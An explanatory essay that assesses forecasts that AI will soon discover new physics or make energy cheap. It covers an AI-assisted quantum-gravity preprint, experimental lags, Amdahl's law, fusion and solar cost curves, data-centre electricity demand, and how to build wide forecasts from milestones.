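Chandrasekaran starts with a causal diamond, the region a signal can pass through on its way from one event to a chosen later one. He solves part of Einstein's equations on the diamond's edges, which are formed by light rays. This leaves a set of quantities that can vary freely, and he turns the relations between them into quantum rules. He then joins neighbouring diamonds by adding up the contributions of every possible state on their shared boundary. Most approaches instead start with a fixed background of space and time and add small quantum ripples.

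He reports that these sums are finite. In one test, two gravitons (the hypothetical particles of gravity) appear and vanish again, and he gets a finite answer where the usual method gives an infinite one. The usual method expands the answer in powers of the strength of gravity before adding up the contributions. A toy sum, much simpler than anything in the preprint, shows how this can go wrong. Let *g* be the strength of a force and *k* the energy of each contribution:

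$$\int_1^\infty \frac{dk}{k(1+gk)} = \ln\frac{1+g}{g}$$

For *g* = 0.01, the answer is about 4.6. But expanding for small *g* before integrating gives 1/*k* as the leading term, and the integral of 1/*k* grows without limit. The infinity comes from the order of the steps, since the original quantity is finite. Chandrasekaran claims that something similar happens with gravity.

He also derives the known formula for a black hole's entropy, a quarter of its horizon area in natural units. His small correction for large black holes agrees with one that the physicist Ashoke Sen found by another method. At low energies, he recovers Einstein's equations with the first quantum corrections. These are good tests to pass, but other physicists had already derived the results, so none of them shows that this theory is better than its rivals.

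Chandrasekaran worked with GPT-6 Astra for several months and used about 400 million tokens, the chunks of text a language model processes. He says he chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges whether an answer matters, while AI agents calculate, try alternatives and review arguments. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) quotes him as saying that human judgement is needed to tell whether a result is legitimate.

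No journal has yet reviewed the preprint, and Lean has not checked it. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* lists gaps that the preprint acknowledges. The theory contains no matter, one step in the argument about the states inside a diamond is heuristic (plausible but unproved), and the theory offers nothing that anyone could measure today. A critic whose analysis Jin summarises raises a deeper problem. In general relativity, the laws must not depend on how anyone labels points in space and time. The critic says that Chandrasekaran takes this property as an axiom and never proves that a consistent theory with it exists. Chandrasekaran says an appendix shows that his version of gravity satisfies the axioms, so other physicists will have to check that appendix closely.

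Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London wrote that the work doesn't come close to a quantum theory of gravity, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*. Oppenheim backs a rival theory, and he used Claude to look for errors in work by another company's AI. Woit, apparently without studying the preprint, called it worthless because he had seen thousands of similar claims fail. This reference-class argument is a fair reason to expect failure, but it doesn't identify a mistake in the preprint. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri was impressed by the volume of work, which he thinks would have taken years before AI.

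At best, then, the preprint is a proposed theory. It will be harder to check than the Yang–Mills proof, where the theory was known and the prize rules specified what to prove. There is no agreement on what a proof of quantum gravity would have to show. In *Some Notes on AI*, Woit writes that formal proof-checking is generally not relevant to fundamental theoretical physics, except perhaps in its most mathematical areas.

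### What Musk's forecast would need

Musk said that Grok might discover new physics in 2026 and would almost certainly have done so by July 2027. The second deadline has not passed, so nobody can mark the forecast wrong yet. Whether it comes true depends largely on the level:

| If "new physics" means | Has any AI done it by December 2026? | Could Grok do it by 9 July 2027? |
|---|---|---|
| A solved calculation | Yes, in February | Quite likely |
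| A proved foundation | Partly, and critics dispute how much | Possible |
| A proposed theory | Arguably, with a physicist in charge | Easily, though it may be a bad theory |
| A confirmed theory | No | Very unlikely |

None of the results described above came from Grok, but other models did well enough on calculations that a similar result from Grok would surprise few physicists. Proposing a theory is an even weaker test, because any chatbot can produce new equations in a few minutes. Requiring a *good* theory makes the test serious, but the referee then has to decide what is good.

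The 95% that "almost certainly" suggests is defensible for a solved calculation but far too high for a confirmed theory. For a theory to be confirmed in the roughly seven months left, Grok would have to produce a prediction that an existing instrument could test almost at once, and two groups would have to measure the effect, rule out errors and publish.

### Why confirmation is slow

Many physicists who are impressed by AI still doubt that it will rewrite physics soon. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

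1. Several rival theories already agree with everything physicists have measured.
2. Only new measurements can choose between them.
3. New measurements need new instruments.
4. Instruments take years or decades to build, however fast anyone thinks.

If all four premises hold, faster theorists will mostly produce more candidate theories. Kevin Goldstein, a theorist at Wits University in Johannesburg, expects the world's best theoretical physicists to be machines within five years. But he thinks a unified theory of quantum gravity is highly unlikely in the near future, because experiments can't easily reach the energies involved. Quantum effects in gravity should become strong at around 10¹⁹ times the energy stored in a proton's mass. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the world's most powerful accelerator, falls short by a factor of nearly a million billion.

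The lag between a prediction and its confirmation has varied enormously:

| Prediction | Made | Confirmed | Lag in years | What the test needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The positron, the electron's antiparticle | 1931 | 1932 | 1 | A cloud chamber |
| The Sun's gravity bends starlight by twice the Newtonian amount | 1915 | 1919 | 4 | An eclipse and some telescopes |
| The neutrino | 1930 | 1956 | 26 | A nuclear reactor |
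| The Higgs boson | 1964 | 2012 | 48 | The LHC |
| Gravitational waves | 1916 | 2015 | 99 | LIGO, a pair of detectors with arms four kilometres long |

Two of these predictions come from general relativity, which Einstein completed in November 1915. Astronomers confirmed the bending of starlight within four years because they already had telescopes and only had to wait for an eclipse. Detecting gravitational waves directly took almost a century because scientists first had to build sensitive enough instruments, although a pair of orbiting stars gave strong indirect evidence in the late 1970s.

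The table includes only predictions that came true, so it understates the typical wait. In the 1970s, theorists proposed supersymmetry, which predicts a partner for every known particle. Nobody has found any of these partners, so the wait is about 50 years so far and may never end.

Future colliders will also be slow to arrive. In 2025, CERN, the laboratory near Geneva that runs the LHC, planned to start an upgraded version around 2030. A proposed successor, in a ring about 91 kilometres long, would start in the late 2040s if governments fund it, and would not reach its highest energies until the 2070s. Nobody has built a collider that large before, so delays would not be surprising.

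### How much faster thinking helps

Even with instant research, someone would still have to build the machines and run the tests. Engineers call this kind of limit Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who described it in 1967. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + \frac{p}{s}}$$

Suppose that thinking is 40% of the work of discovering and confirming a theory, and that AI makes it 100 times faster. Then

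$$S = \frac{1}{0.6 + 0.004} \approx 1.66$$

The whole job goes 1.66 times faster. Infinitely fast thinking would raise that only to 1.67. The same speedup would cut the Higgs boson's 48 years between prediction and discovery to 29, moving the discovery from 2012 to about 1993, before CERN approved the LHC in 1994.

At the OpenAI event in April, speakers talked of a decade's worth of scientific progress in a year. If thinking became 100 times faster, research would speed up tenfold only if thinking had made up about 91% of the work. That share may be realistic for pure theory and is probably too low for mathematics. It looks far too high for particle physics, where the next large machine is decades away.

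The 40% is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real share. That share depends on which kinds of thinking AI can do. Daniel Harlow, a theorist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Understanding AI that he is "like 95% done already" by the time he has something to calculate. If AI only calculates, *p* for his work is 5%, and even instant calculation would make him just 1.05 times faster. If AI can also choose good questions, *p* could rise close to 100% for theorists like him, though experiments would take as long as before.

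Checking is also slow, and AI has given physicists more to check. The gluon proof took a machine 12 hours, and the physicists then spent a week on it. OpenAI's models produced the Yang–Mills proof on 9 September, according to the announcement that Woit quotes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, and the committee approved it 62 days later. From January to October 2026, physicists submitted about 30% more papers on high-energy theory to the main preprint server than in the same months of 2025. The largest annual rise in the previous two decades was 8%. Nobody has time to read all the papers, so a correct theory could go unnoticed among the incorrect ones. AI may take over some of the checking, as Astra did when it corrected the experts' answers.

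Amdahl's formula treats the other 60% as fixed. People who expect faster progress dispute this assumption, arguing that physicists may not need new data or that AI could help them collect it sooner.

### Whether existing data could be enough

Einstein's first success with general relativity used old observations. Mercury's orbit slowly rotates, and astronomers had known for decades that it rotated about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Einstein calculated the extra amount from his new equations without adjusting anything. An AI with all of today's data might likewise derive another unexplained number from new equations.

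This is a serious reply, because physicists already have plenty of unexplained observations to work with and may not always need a new instrument. Examples include dark matter and the tiny masses of neutrinos, which had no mass in the original Standard Model. Physicists also have vast archives of data from telescopes and the LHC. An article about AI-designed experiments, carried by the Bengali site Bongshomoy, describes software that found the symmetries of Einstein's relativity in LHC data. Physicists already knew those symmetries, but the same methods might find an unknown one.

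The Mercury example also shows that such a success requires an observation that the accepted theory gets wrong. Quantum gravity has no known equivalent of the 43 arcseconds, which would be a measurement that disagrees with both existing theories in a way that only quantum gravity could explain. The new theory must also leave little room for adjustment, since a theory with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost anything.

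AI makes that second requirement more important. Suppose that a wrong theory has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching some unexplained number by luck. If a physicist spends years on a single theory and it matches, the match is impressive. If an AI tries 1,000 independent wrong theories, the chance that at least one matches is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

When theories are easy to produce, a match with old data becomes weaker evidence, and physicists have more reason to demand a prediction of something new. They demanded one even from Einstein, and the 1919 eclipse provided the test. Science 2.0 counts that as the real prediction and his explanation of Mercury's orbit as a "postdiction". Old data could therefore lead physicists to the right theory quickly, but they would probably still want a new measurement before accepting it, and that could take four years or a hundred.

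### Whether AI could speed up the experiments

AI might also design better instruments. The same article describes AI-generated designs for LIGO that looked strange to physicists but worked on paper. One physicist estimated that the detectors could have been 10 or 15% more sensitive if their builders had known of these ideas from the start. Aephraim Steinberg of the University of Toronto was impressed because thousands of people had thought about LIGO for 40 years and missed these ideas.

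With a detector 10 or 15% more sensitive, astronomers would have found a third to a half more events in the same observing time. The strength of a gravitational wave is inversely proportional to the distance from its source, so a detector that is 10% more sensitive can detect events 10% further away and covers 1.1³, or 1.33, times the volume of space. A 15% improvement increases the volume 1.52 times.

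But this would hardly have changed the date of the discovery. The upgraded detectors detected their first wave in September 2015, just before their first official observing run was due to begin. Almost all of the wait was spent inventing, funding and building them. A better design shortens the wait only if it makes the instrument smaller, cheaper or easier to build, and a more sensitive design may do none of these.

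AI could save much more time by finding a test that needs no large machine. A theorist usually knows a few kinds of experiment well, while a model trained on most of the literature could compare a new theory's predictions with what every working instrument can measure. For a new dark matter particle, this might reveal a test that takes months. For quantum gravity, physicists have already looked hard for effects large enough to measure in a laboratory, but have found nothing that confirms any candidate theory.

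## Cheap energy: what would count and what limits the speed

Checking whether energy has become cheap takes no particle collider, because power companies publish their prices. But electricity has several prices, and one can fall while another rises. (Electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. Fusion plants and solar panels mostly produce electricity, though, so forecasts of cheap energy are largely forecasts of its price.)

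### Four prices

The levelised cost of a power plant is its lifetime cost divided by its lifetime output, both discounted to the present. It excludes costs outside the plant. The wholesale price is what generators receive for electricity in a particular hour. In most markets, the most expensive plant needed in that hour sets the price for all of them, so the price can fall below zero on a sunny afternoon.

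Full system cost adds the storage, backup plants and long-distance lines needed to deliver electricity when people want it. The household bill adds local wires, taxes and the supplier's costs, and also depends on how much electricity the household uses.

Each price needs its own resolution criterion. Here is one workable set, in 2025 dollars, where $10 per megawatt-hour is the same as 1 cent per kilowatt-hour:

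| Price | Energy counts as cheap if, by the stated year |
|---|---|
| Levelised cost | Ten plants of one type, in at least three countries, have audited costs averaging below $20 per megawatt-hour |
| Wholesale price | The yearly average stays below $20 per megawatt-hour in three large markets for three years in a row |
| Full system cost | A national grid delivers power all year for less than $40 per megawatt-hour, counting plants, storage, backup and lines |
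| Household bill | The median household in a named country pays half its 2025 price per kilowatt-hour, after inflation and without new subsidies |

The thresholds are debatable, but a forecaster who picks any row has at least specified which price will fall. The last row uses the price per kilowatt-hour rather than the household bill because a family's bill can rise when it buys an electric car, even if electricity gets cheaper.

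The household bill is the hardest of the four to lower. An American household paid roughly 17 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025, and a little over half of that was for generating the electricity. If generation cost 9 cents, halving that cost would lower the price to 12.5 cents, a fall of about a quarter. Even if generation were free, the household would still pay 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### Too cheap to meter

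In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, made the most famous forecast of cheap energy. He told a meeting of science writers that they could expect their children to have "electrical energy too cheap to meter", but he gave no year. In the same passage he predicted an end to great famines and a much longer human lifespan.

People still argue about whether Strauss meant fission or fusion. In 1980, the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, argued that he was thinking of fusion but couldn't mention it because the American research programme was secret. The historian Thomas Wellock finds this unlikely in *Too Cheap to Meter*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Strauss's papers contain no sign of it, and his staff's suggestions for the speech concerned fission. A few days after the speech, when reporters asked him about commercial power from "atomic piles",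 meaning fission reactors, he repeated the claim and said the day might be "close at hand". A year later he revealed the fusion programme and called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

The power industry disliked the phrase from the start. The president of one Ohio utility called it a myth because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. He was right, since uranium fuel costs an American plant only about half a cent per kilowatt-hour and most of the money goes into building the plant. The 75 American reactors whose construction began between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, about three times their original estimates. The newest two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost around $35 billion for 2.2 gigawatts, or roughly $16,000 per kilowatt, and the second opened in 2024, seven years late.

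Strauss compared his future electricity to water, which many cities then supplied for a flat fee. Flat fees make sense when supplying an extra unit costs almost nothing, which is nearly true of a nuclear plant that is already running. But the fee still has to pay for the plant, so customers could face high bills even if electricity were too cheap to meter.

### Free fuel and the cost of the plant

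A plant with free fuel still has to repay the people who financed it. If a plant costs *K* dollars per kilowatt, the interest rate is *r*, the loan lasts *n* years and the plant runs for a share *f* of the 8,760 hours in a year, the capital cost per kilowatt-hour is

$$c = \frac{K}{8760 f} \cdot \frac{r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

Take a plant that costs $5,000 per kilowatt, financed at 8% over 30 years and running 90% of the time. The yearly payment is $444 per kilowatt, and each kilowatt produces 7,884 kilowatt-hours a year, so capital alone costs 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. To get that down to 1 cent, the plant would have to cost about $890 per kilowatt. The interest rate matters nearly as much as the engineering:

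| Plant cost per kilowatt | At 3% interest | At 5% | At 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16,000 (about the cost of Vogtle) | 10.4 cents | 13.2 cents | 18.0 cents |
| $5,000 | 3.2 cents | 4.1 cents | 5.6 cents |
| $890 | 0.6 cents | 0.7 cents | 1.0 cent |

None of these figures includes staff or repairs. They also leave out the interest that builds up during construction, unless the plant cost already includes it. Eight years of construction at 8% interest would add about a third, raising 5.6 cents to 7.5, according to an approximation that *Too cheap to meter?* (Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues, 2026) uses for fusion plants.

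Fusion fuel may not be free either. A laser fusion plant would burn manufactured pellets, each releasing about 100 megajoules. With a 40% efficient turbine, each pellet would yield 11 kilowatt-hours of electricity. To add no more than 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, a pellet can cost at most 11 cents, even though it has to be almost perfectly round. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, notes that the National Ignition Facility is much further from what a practical plant needs on pellet cost than on energy.

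### What fusion plants might cost

Nobody has built a commercial fusion plant, so every estimate of its cost is based on a design on paper. Böhnlein and her co-authors, most of them at the Technical University of Berlin, gathered data from 56 studies published between 1975 and 2024. For each type of plant, they calculated the levelised cost 10,000 times, each time drawing construction and upkeep costs at random from the published range. For magnetic fusion, the average construction cost in the studies was $12,592 per kilowatt for a first plant and $6,086 for a tenth, in 2018 dollars.

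| Estimate | First plant, per megawatt-hour | Later plants, per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Böhnlein and colleagues, magnetic fusion | $207 | $115 for the tenth |
| Böhnlein and colleagues, laser and other inertial fusion | Too little data | $110 for the tenth |
| Böhnlein and colleagues, hybrids of the two | Too little data | $144 for the tenth |
| A 2026 student project at Duke University | $313 | $45 for a mature plant |
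| Targets of most fusion start-ups | $50–80 | Not given |

The Duke project is *The Economics of Fusion Energy* (2026), and the start-ups' targets come from the anonymous website Live in the Future. In 2025 dollars, the Berlin figures for magnetic fusion are about $265 and $145. So the start-ups hope to sell power from their first commercial plants for less than a third of the design studies' estimates.

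The design studies themselves are probably too optimistic. The Berlin figures leave out waste, decommissioning and the replacement of worn parts, even though a fusion reactor wears out its walls. According to *Fusion Power Plant Cost Modeling Uncertainties*, from the UK's fusion agency, engineers usually estimate the cost of early designs by comparing them with existing technology, and then have to correct the estimates for optimism.

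Most of the disagreement about the cost of later plants comes from the learning rate, the percentage by which costs fall each time production doubles. Published costs for magnetic fusion imply an average rate of 19.5%. Historical rates for fission are 2 to 15%, and in some countries costs rose as more plants were built. Lingxi Tang and colleagues at ETH Zurich estimated a rate of 2 to 8% for fusion, based on its unit size, its complexity and the need to adapt each plant to its site.

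If the first plant costs $12,592 per kilowatt, the learning rate decides nearly everything:

| Fall per doubling | Cost of the tenth plant | Plants needed to reach $5,000 | Plants needed to reach $890 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5% | $6,100 | 19 | About 4,750 |
| 8% | $9,500 | About 2,200 | About 3.7 billion |
| 2% | $11,800 | Tens of trillions | Not worth calculating |

If fusion's capital cost fell 19.5% with each doubling of the capacity built, it would reach 1 cent per kilowatt-hour only after the world had built more than enough one-gigawatt plants to supply all the electricity it now uses. If it fell 8% with each doubling, reaching that cost would take nearly one plant for every two people on Earth. Learning alone is too slow, so a forecast of very cheap fusion power has to assume a much cheaper first plant.

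A fusion plant can be profitable without making energy cheap. Dennis Whyte of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his co-authors propose a measure called economic *Q*, the capital a fusion plant earns over its lifetime divided by the capital it uses up, according to MIT (2026). The plant makes money if this exceeds 1. The Duke project finds that data centres are willing to pay $110 to $115 per megawatt-hour for clean power that is always available. A plant that produced power at $100 per megawatt-hour would sell to them at a profit and fulfil Altman's five-year forecast, but its electricity would cost more than twice as much as power from a new solar farm.

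### Solar power, where forecasters were too slow

Solar power is the best reason to distrust pessimists about energy. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, looked at 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of building solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from nine teams whose models inform climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. At that rate, a system that cost $100 at the start would cost about $20 after ten years, compared with about $77 at the average projected rate and $54 at 6%.

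Projected solar costs were too high partly because modellers had set minimum costs to keep their models from projecting implausibly fast installation. Actual costs repeatedly fell below those minimums. The modellers also intended their results as projections of what would follow from certain assumptions, not as forecasts, but governments planning power grids may have paid little attention to the distinction.

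Projections of how many solar panels people would install did no better. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes a long-term outlook every year. Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, describes how the outlook's main scenario kept showing yearly installations staying flat, with each new edition starting from the latest, higher figure. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer point out in pv magazine that even in the IEA's ambitious 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions, installations peak at 657 gigawatts a year in 2040. The world installed about 600 gigawatts in 2024.

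Extending past cost trends would have predicted energy costs better than most experts did. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) checks past forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts and the others from models that extended each technology's cost trend over time or with production. The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often, and their medians were closer to it. Experts also tended to give narrower ranges. Both methods underestimated progress in almost every technology, but the models were less pessimistic.

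For their own forecasts, Way and his co-authors use a version of the production curve that other researchers had already tested on 50 technologies. Those researchers made about 6,000 forecasts from past data, up to 20 years ahead, and the errors were about as large as the method predicted. This is much better evidence than most forecasters have. Way and his co-authors then tested the method on past costs of solar, wind and batteries, and most of the later costs fell within its 95% ranges. But this second test used the actual later production of each technology, which a real forecaster also has to guess.

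Battery prices surprised forecasters even more. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes a database of 1,100 expert forecasts that together put battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024, 26 years early.

*Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a review for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) by Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026), reports that electricity from new large solar farms cost an average of $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025, while onshore wind cost $33. Solar had cost $43 a year earlier (PV Tech, *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*). IRENA still expects costs to fall until 2035, but less steeply than before. The cost of grid batteries that store four hours of power fell by close to 30% in one year, to about $140 per kilowatt-hour. It was $2,634 in 2010 (Energy-Storage.news,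 *IRENA*).

Cheap batteries matter because levelised cost makes solar look cheaper than it is by leaving out the cost of supplying power at night. Aris (2026), in *Solar-plus-storage fall below those of fossil fuels*, gives IRENA's estimates for solar farms with enough storage to supply power around the clock. In sunny regions this costs $54 to $82 per megawatt-hour, compared with $70 to $85 for new coal plants in China and over $100 for new gas plants worldwide. The solar-plus-storage estimate is the closest of these figures to a full system cost, but it excludes the wider grid, and the cost would be higher in cloudy countries.

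Installations may now be levelling off. The world added 456 gigawatts of solar in 2023 and 602 in 2024, according to REN21's *Renewables 2025 Global Status Report* (2025). For 2025, PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* gives a total only slightly above 600, more than half of it in China, where developers rushed to finish projects before the rules changed. In October 2025 the IEA forecast about 3,600 gigawatts of additions from 2025 to 2030, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). That averages 600 a year, or almost no growth. The agency has wrongly forecast flat installations many times before, although they must level off eventually. Lopez and his co-authors expect 1,000 gigawatts a year before the decade ends.

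### Why solar is a poor guide to fusion

A large solar panel produces around 500 watts in full sun, so 600 gigawatts a year is more than a billion panels. A manufacturer can change its process, see the result within weeks and use what it learned on the next million panels. A fusion company that builds one-gigawatt plants might wait ten years to learn whether a design change worked. A family can also put a few panels on its roof at the risk of a few thousand dollars, while only a government or a very large company can order a power station. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* makes the general point that small, modular technologies spread faster because each purchase carries less risk.

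According to Live in the Future, Princeton fusion researcher Egemen Kolemen told MIT Technology Review that the ETH Zurich study may repeat the solar pessimists' mistake. His worry is reasonable, because experts who rate fusion as hopelessly complex today may be judging designs that nobody will build.

Researchers have tested much the same method on solar panels, onshore wind and solar-thermal plants. Experts rate a technology's complexity and need for customisation, and never guess its cost directly. The resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs 83 to 100% of the time, according to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, so the method would not obviously have missed solar's fall in cost. But the test took place after solar had become cheap, and experts who already knew that may have found it easy to rate panels as simple.

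Fusion companies that could mass-produce a small reactor have the best chance of repeating solar's fall in cost. Helion's 50-megawatt plant is a step toward that, though its capacity is still 100,000 times that of a solar panel.

### What AI has contributed so far

AI could make energy cheaper by helping engineers design power plants, run them for more hours or find better materials. Some of this has been done in experiments, but the rest is mostly claims made in press releases.

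The best evidence that AI can help with fusion comes from plasma control, where teams have tested it on working tokamaks. In 2022, Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained an AI system in a simulator and then let it run the 19 magnetic coils of a tokamak in Lausanne. The system held the plasma in several shapes, including two separate plasmas at once, in runs of about two seconds. In 2024, a team that included Kolemen used AI on a tokamak in San Diego to predict a common instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and avoid it. Neither tokamak produces electricity.

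Commonwealth Fusion Systems now works with DeepMind and the chip maker Nvidia on SPARC. Fortune (2026) reports that the company likens DeepMind's software to a co-pilot and SPARC's digital twin, a detailed computer model of the machine, to a virtual aeroplane. Its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, is optimistic that the twin will speed up the commercial plant, ARC, but nobody can check this yet because SPARC hasn't run.

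DeepMind announced in 2023 that its software had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising materials. Chemists who examined a sample found little that was both new and useful. Predicting a crystal is an input milestone toward an output such as a cheaper battery or a reactor wall that withstands neutrons. IRENA's *91% of New Renewable Projects Now Cheaper Than Fossil Fuels Alternatives* credits AI tools with making power grids more responsive, but gives no figures.

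The capital-cost formula gives an idea of how much such improvements could be worth. For the $5,000 plant at 8%:

| Improvement | Capital cost before | Capital cost after |
|---|---|---|
| Better control raises running time from 75% to 90% | 6.8 cents | 5.6 cents |
| Better planning cuts construction from eight years to four | 7.5 cents | 6.6 cents |
| A simpler design halves the cost of the plant | 5.6 cents | 2.8 cents |

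Only the second row includes interest during construction. Better control and planning would help, but only a much cheaper machine would bring the cost close to 1 cent. AI might find one, but the measured results so far are about control.

### AI's own demand for electricity

AI also uses a lot of electricity, which pushes prices up. The IEA estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected that to reach about 945 by 2030. AI accounts for only part of this use but much of the growth. The increase is manageable on a world scale, since the solar panels installed in 2025 alone should produce something like 790 terawatt-hours a year, more than the expected rise of 530. But data centres need power at night too, and they cluster in a few places, where they compete for the same power plants and lines.

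The clearest effect on prices is in PJM, the grid that serves 13 states in the eastern United States and the world's largest cluster of data centres, in Virginia. PJM pays power plants to be available at peak demand and sets the price by auction. That price rose from $29 per megawatt per day to $270 for the year that began in June 2025, and to $329 for the next. If customers' average use is half their peak use, the first increase adds about 2 cents per kilowatt-hour. In New Jersey, household bills rose 17 to 20% in June 2025, mostly because of that increase.

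PJM's independent market monitor simulated the first of these auctions without the data centres, and concluded that they accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total. Many of those data centres didn't exist yet, but they counted because the auction pays for capacity to meet forecast demand. The estimate depends on the monitor's model. The closure of old power plants and changes to the auction rules also raised the price.

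Elsewhere the effect is harder to find, and it may even be the opposite. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle compared American states from 2019 to 2024 and found that retail prices tended to rise less where demand grew fastest, because the fixed cost of the grid was spread over more kilowatt-hours. Their data end before the PJM increases. A new data centre can lower its neighbours' bills when the grid has spare capacity, but it raises them when the utility has to build more. American household prices rose by about 5% in 2025, faster than inflation. Gas prices, storm repairs and the replacement of old wires all contributed, and nobody has separated AI's share nationwide.

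## Building a wide forecast from input and output milestones

A forecaster can turn one predicted year into a wide-band forecast, a long range of years with probabilities, by splitting the wait into parts. On a sheet of paper, they can list the milestones between today and the event, estimate how long the lag before each one might last, add the lags together, and leave some probability that the last step never comes. The usual mistake is to add up only the best guess for each lag, which tends to give a date that is too early.

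### Adding two lags by hand

Suppose a new kind of power plant needs research, which ends with a working prototype, and then construction, which ends with a plant that sells electricity. Each stage is equally likely to take 3, 10 or 30 years, and the length of one says nothing about the length of the other. That makes nine equally likely totals:

| | Construction: 3 years | Construction: 10 years | Construction: 30 years |
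|---|---|---|---|
| Research: 3 years | 6 | 13 | 33 |
| Research: 10 years | 13 | 20 | 40 |
| Research: 30 years | 33 | 40 | 60 |

The median for each stage is 10 years, so it is tempting to forecast 20 for the whole project. But only four of the nine totals are 20 years or less, and the true median is 33. One slow stage is enough to make the project slow, and five of the nine cases contain at least one. (Averages do add up. Each stage averages 14.3 years and the project averages 28.7.)

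If AI makes research ten times faster, the research takes 0.3, 1 or 3 years, and the median total falls from 33 years to 11. A third of the cases still take 30 years or more, because construction is no faster.

These figures assume that the stages are independent, and often they aren't. A shortage of money or trained engineers would slow both research and construction. If the two stages always took the same time, the only possible totals would be 6, 20 and 60 years. The median would drop back to 20, but the chance of a 60-year wait would rise from one in nine to one in three. Positive correlation like this makes both very early and very late dates more likely. The correlation can also be negative, for instance if a team rushes its prototype and leaves the hard problems for the builders. If slow construction always followed quick research and vice versa, every total would be 20 or 33 years.

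The last adjustment is for failure. If *q* is the chance that the final step never comes, and *F*(*t*) is the chance of finishing within *t* years if it does come, then

$$P(\text{finished within } t \text{ years}) = (1-q)\,F(t)$$

With a *q* of 20%, the chance of finishing within 20 years falls from 44% to 36%. The median barely stays at 33 years, and at a *q* of 30% it rises to 40. If *q* is above 10%, the 80% interval has a start year but no end year, and if *q* is above 50%, there is no median date.

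Choosing the milestones is harder than the arithmetic. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *Fourth step on the path to fusion energy* lists a stable plasma, a plasma heated to 10 million degrees Celsius, a high score on a combined measure of temperature, density and heat retention, and then a gain above 1. All four come before net electricity, so a forecast of cheap power needs more steps after them. Some are easy to forget, such as expanding the supply chain. According to Physics World, speakers at a fusion conference warned that the suppliers of superconducting wire and high-grade optics can't yet support a growing industry. One way to allow for missing steps is to add an extra delay to the forecast.

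### Published forecasts to start from

Fusion has the most published forecasts. On Metaculus, the page for *Will a practical nuclear fusion reactor first be developed in China?* (Anthony, 2018) also includes forecasts for a first 100-megawatt plant, a private company's first yearly profit, and fusion supplying 0.1% of the world's energy. Each forecast has a median and two quartiles, the dates by which the event has a 25% and a 75% chance of having happened. The range between the quartiles covers only half the probability, so an 80% interval would be wider.

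The dates aren't always consistent. The page for *When will a fusion reactor reach ignition?* (Mati_Roy, 2020) gives October 2043 as the median for a wall-plug gain of 1, meaning a machine releases as much fusion energy as it draws in electricity. A useful power plant has to do better than that, yet the median for the 100-megawatt plant is ten months earlier. Only 32 people forecast the gain, while 254 forecast the plant, so these are probably two groups with different opinions. Metaculus resolved the ignition question as "Ambiguous" in December 2022, the month the National Ignition Facility announced ignition.

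Betting sites vary widely in how well they define their fusion questions. Solflare's *When will nuclear fusion be achieved?* describes a contract that implied a 32% chance before 2030 and a 53% chance before 2040, but it doesn't define "achieved". Its list of bodies that can verify the outcome includes the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars. *Will we get fusion reactors before 2030?* on Manifold, where people bet play money, has a much better rule. It requires a reactor to run for 24 hours while making at least as much electricity as it needs, and bettors gave that a 17% chance.

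Manifold's *When will the first commercially viable nuclear fusion power plant be built?* is one of the few questions that allow the answer "never", and bettors gave that answer 2%. They also gave a 60% chance to a plant before 2035, while Metaculus gives a 100-megawatt plant only about a 25% chance by then. Bettors on these small markets can be careless, as when Manifold's *Will we get fusion reactors before 2040?* had fusion at 71% before 2040 and 70% before 2041, although a later deadline can't lower the chance.

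Forecasts about physics are fewer and vaguer. Two nearly identical questions listed beside Manifold's *Big Mysteries in Physics Survey* give a 27% and a 29% chance that someone finds a theory of everything by 2040. Neither title makes clear whether "found" means proposed or confirmed. A third question gives a 47% chance that a unified theory of quantum gravity will "usurp the Standard Model" before 2045, which sounds like a harder test.

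One physics question, whether gravity is quantum, does concern a measurement. In Quantum Foundations Podcast's *This Quantum Gravity Experiment Will Rewrite Physics* (2025), the physicist Vlatko Vedral claims that a test is possible within five years. One proposal is to check whether gravity alone can entangle two small masses, which means linking their quantum states. Most physicists think classical gravity couldn't do this. Bettors on Manifold gave a 16% chance that we will know by the end of 2030 whether gravity is quantum.

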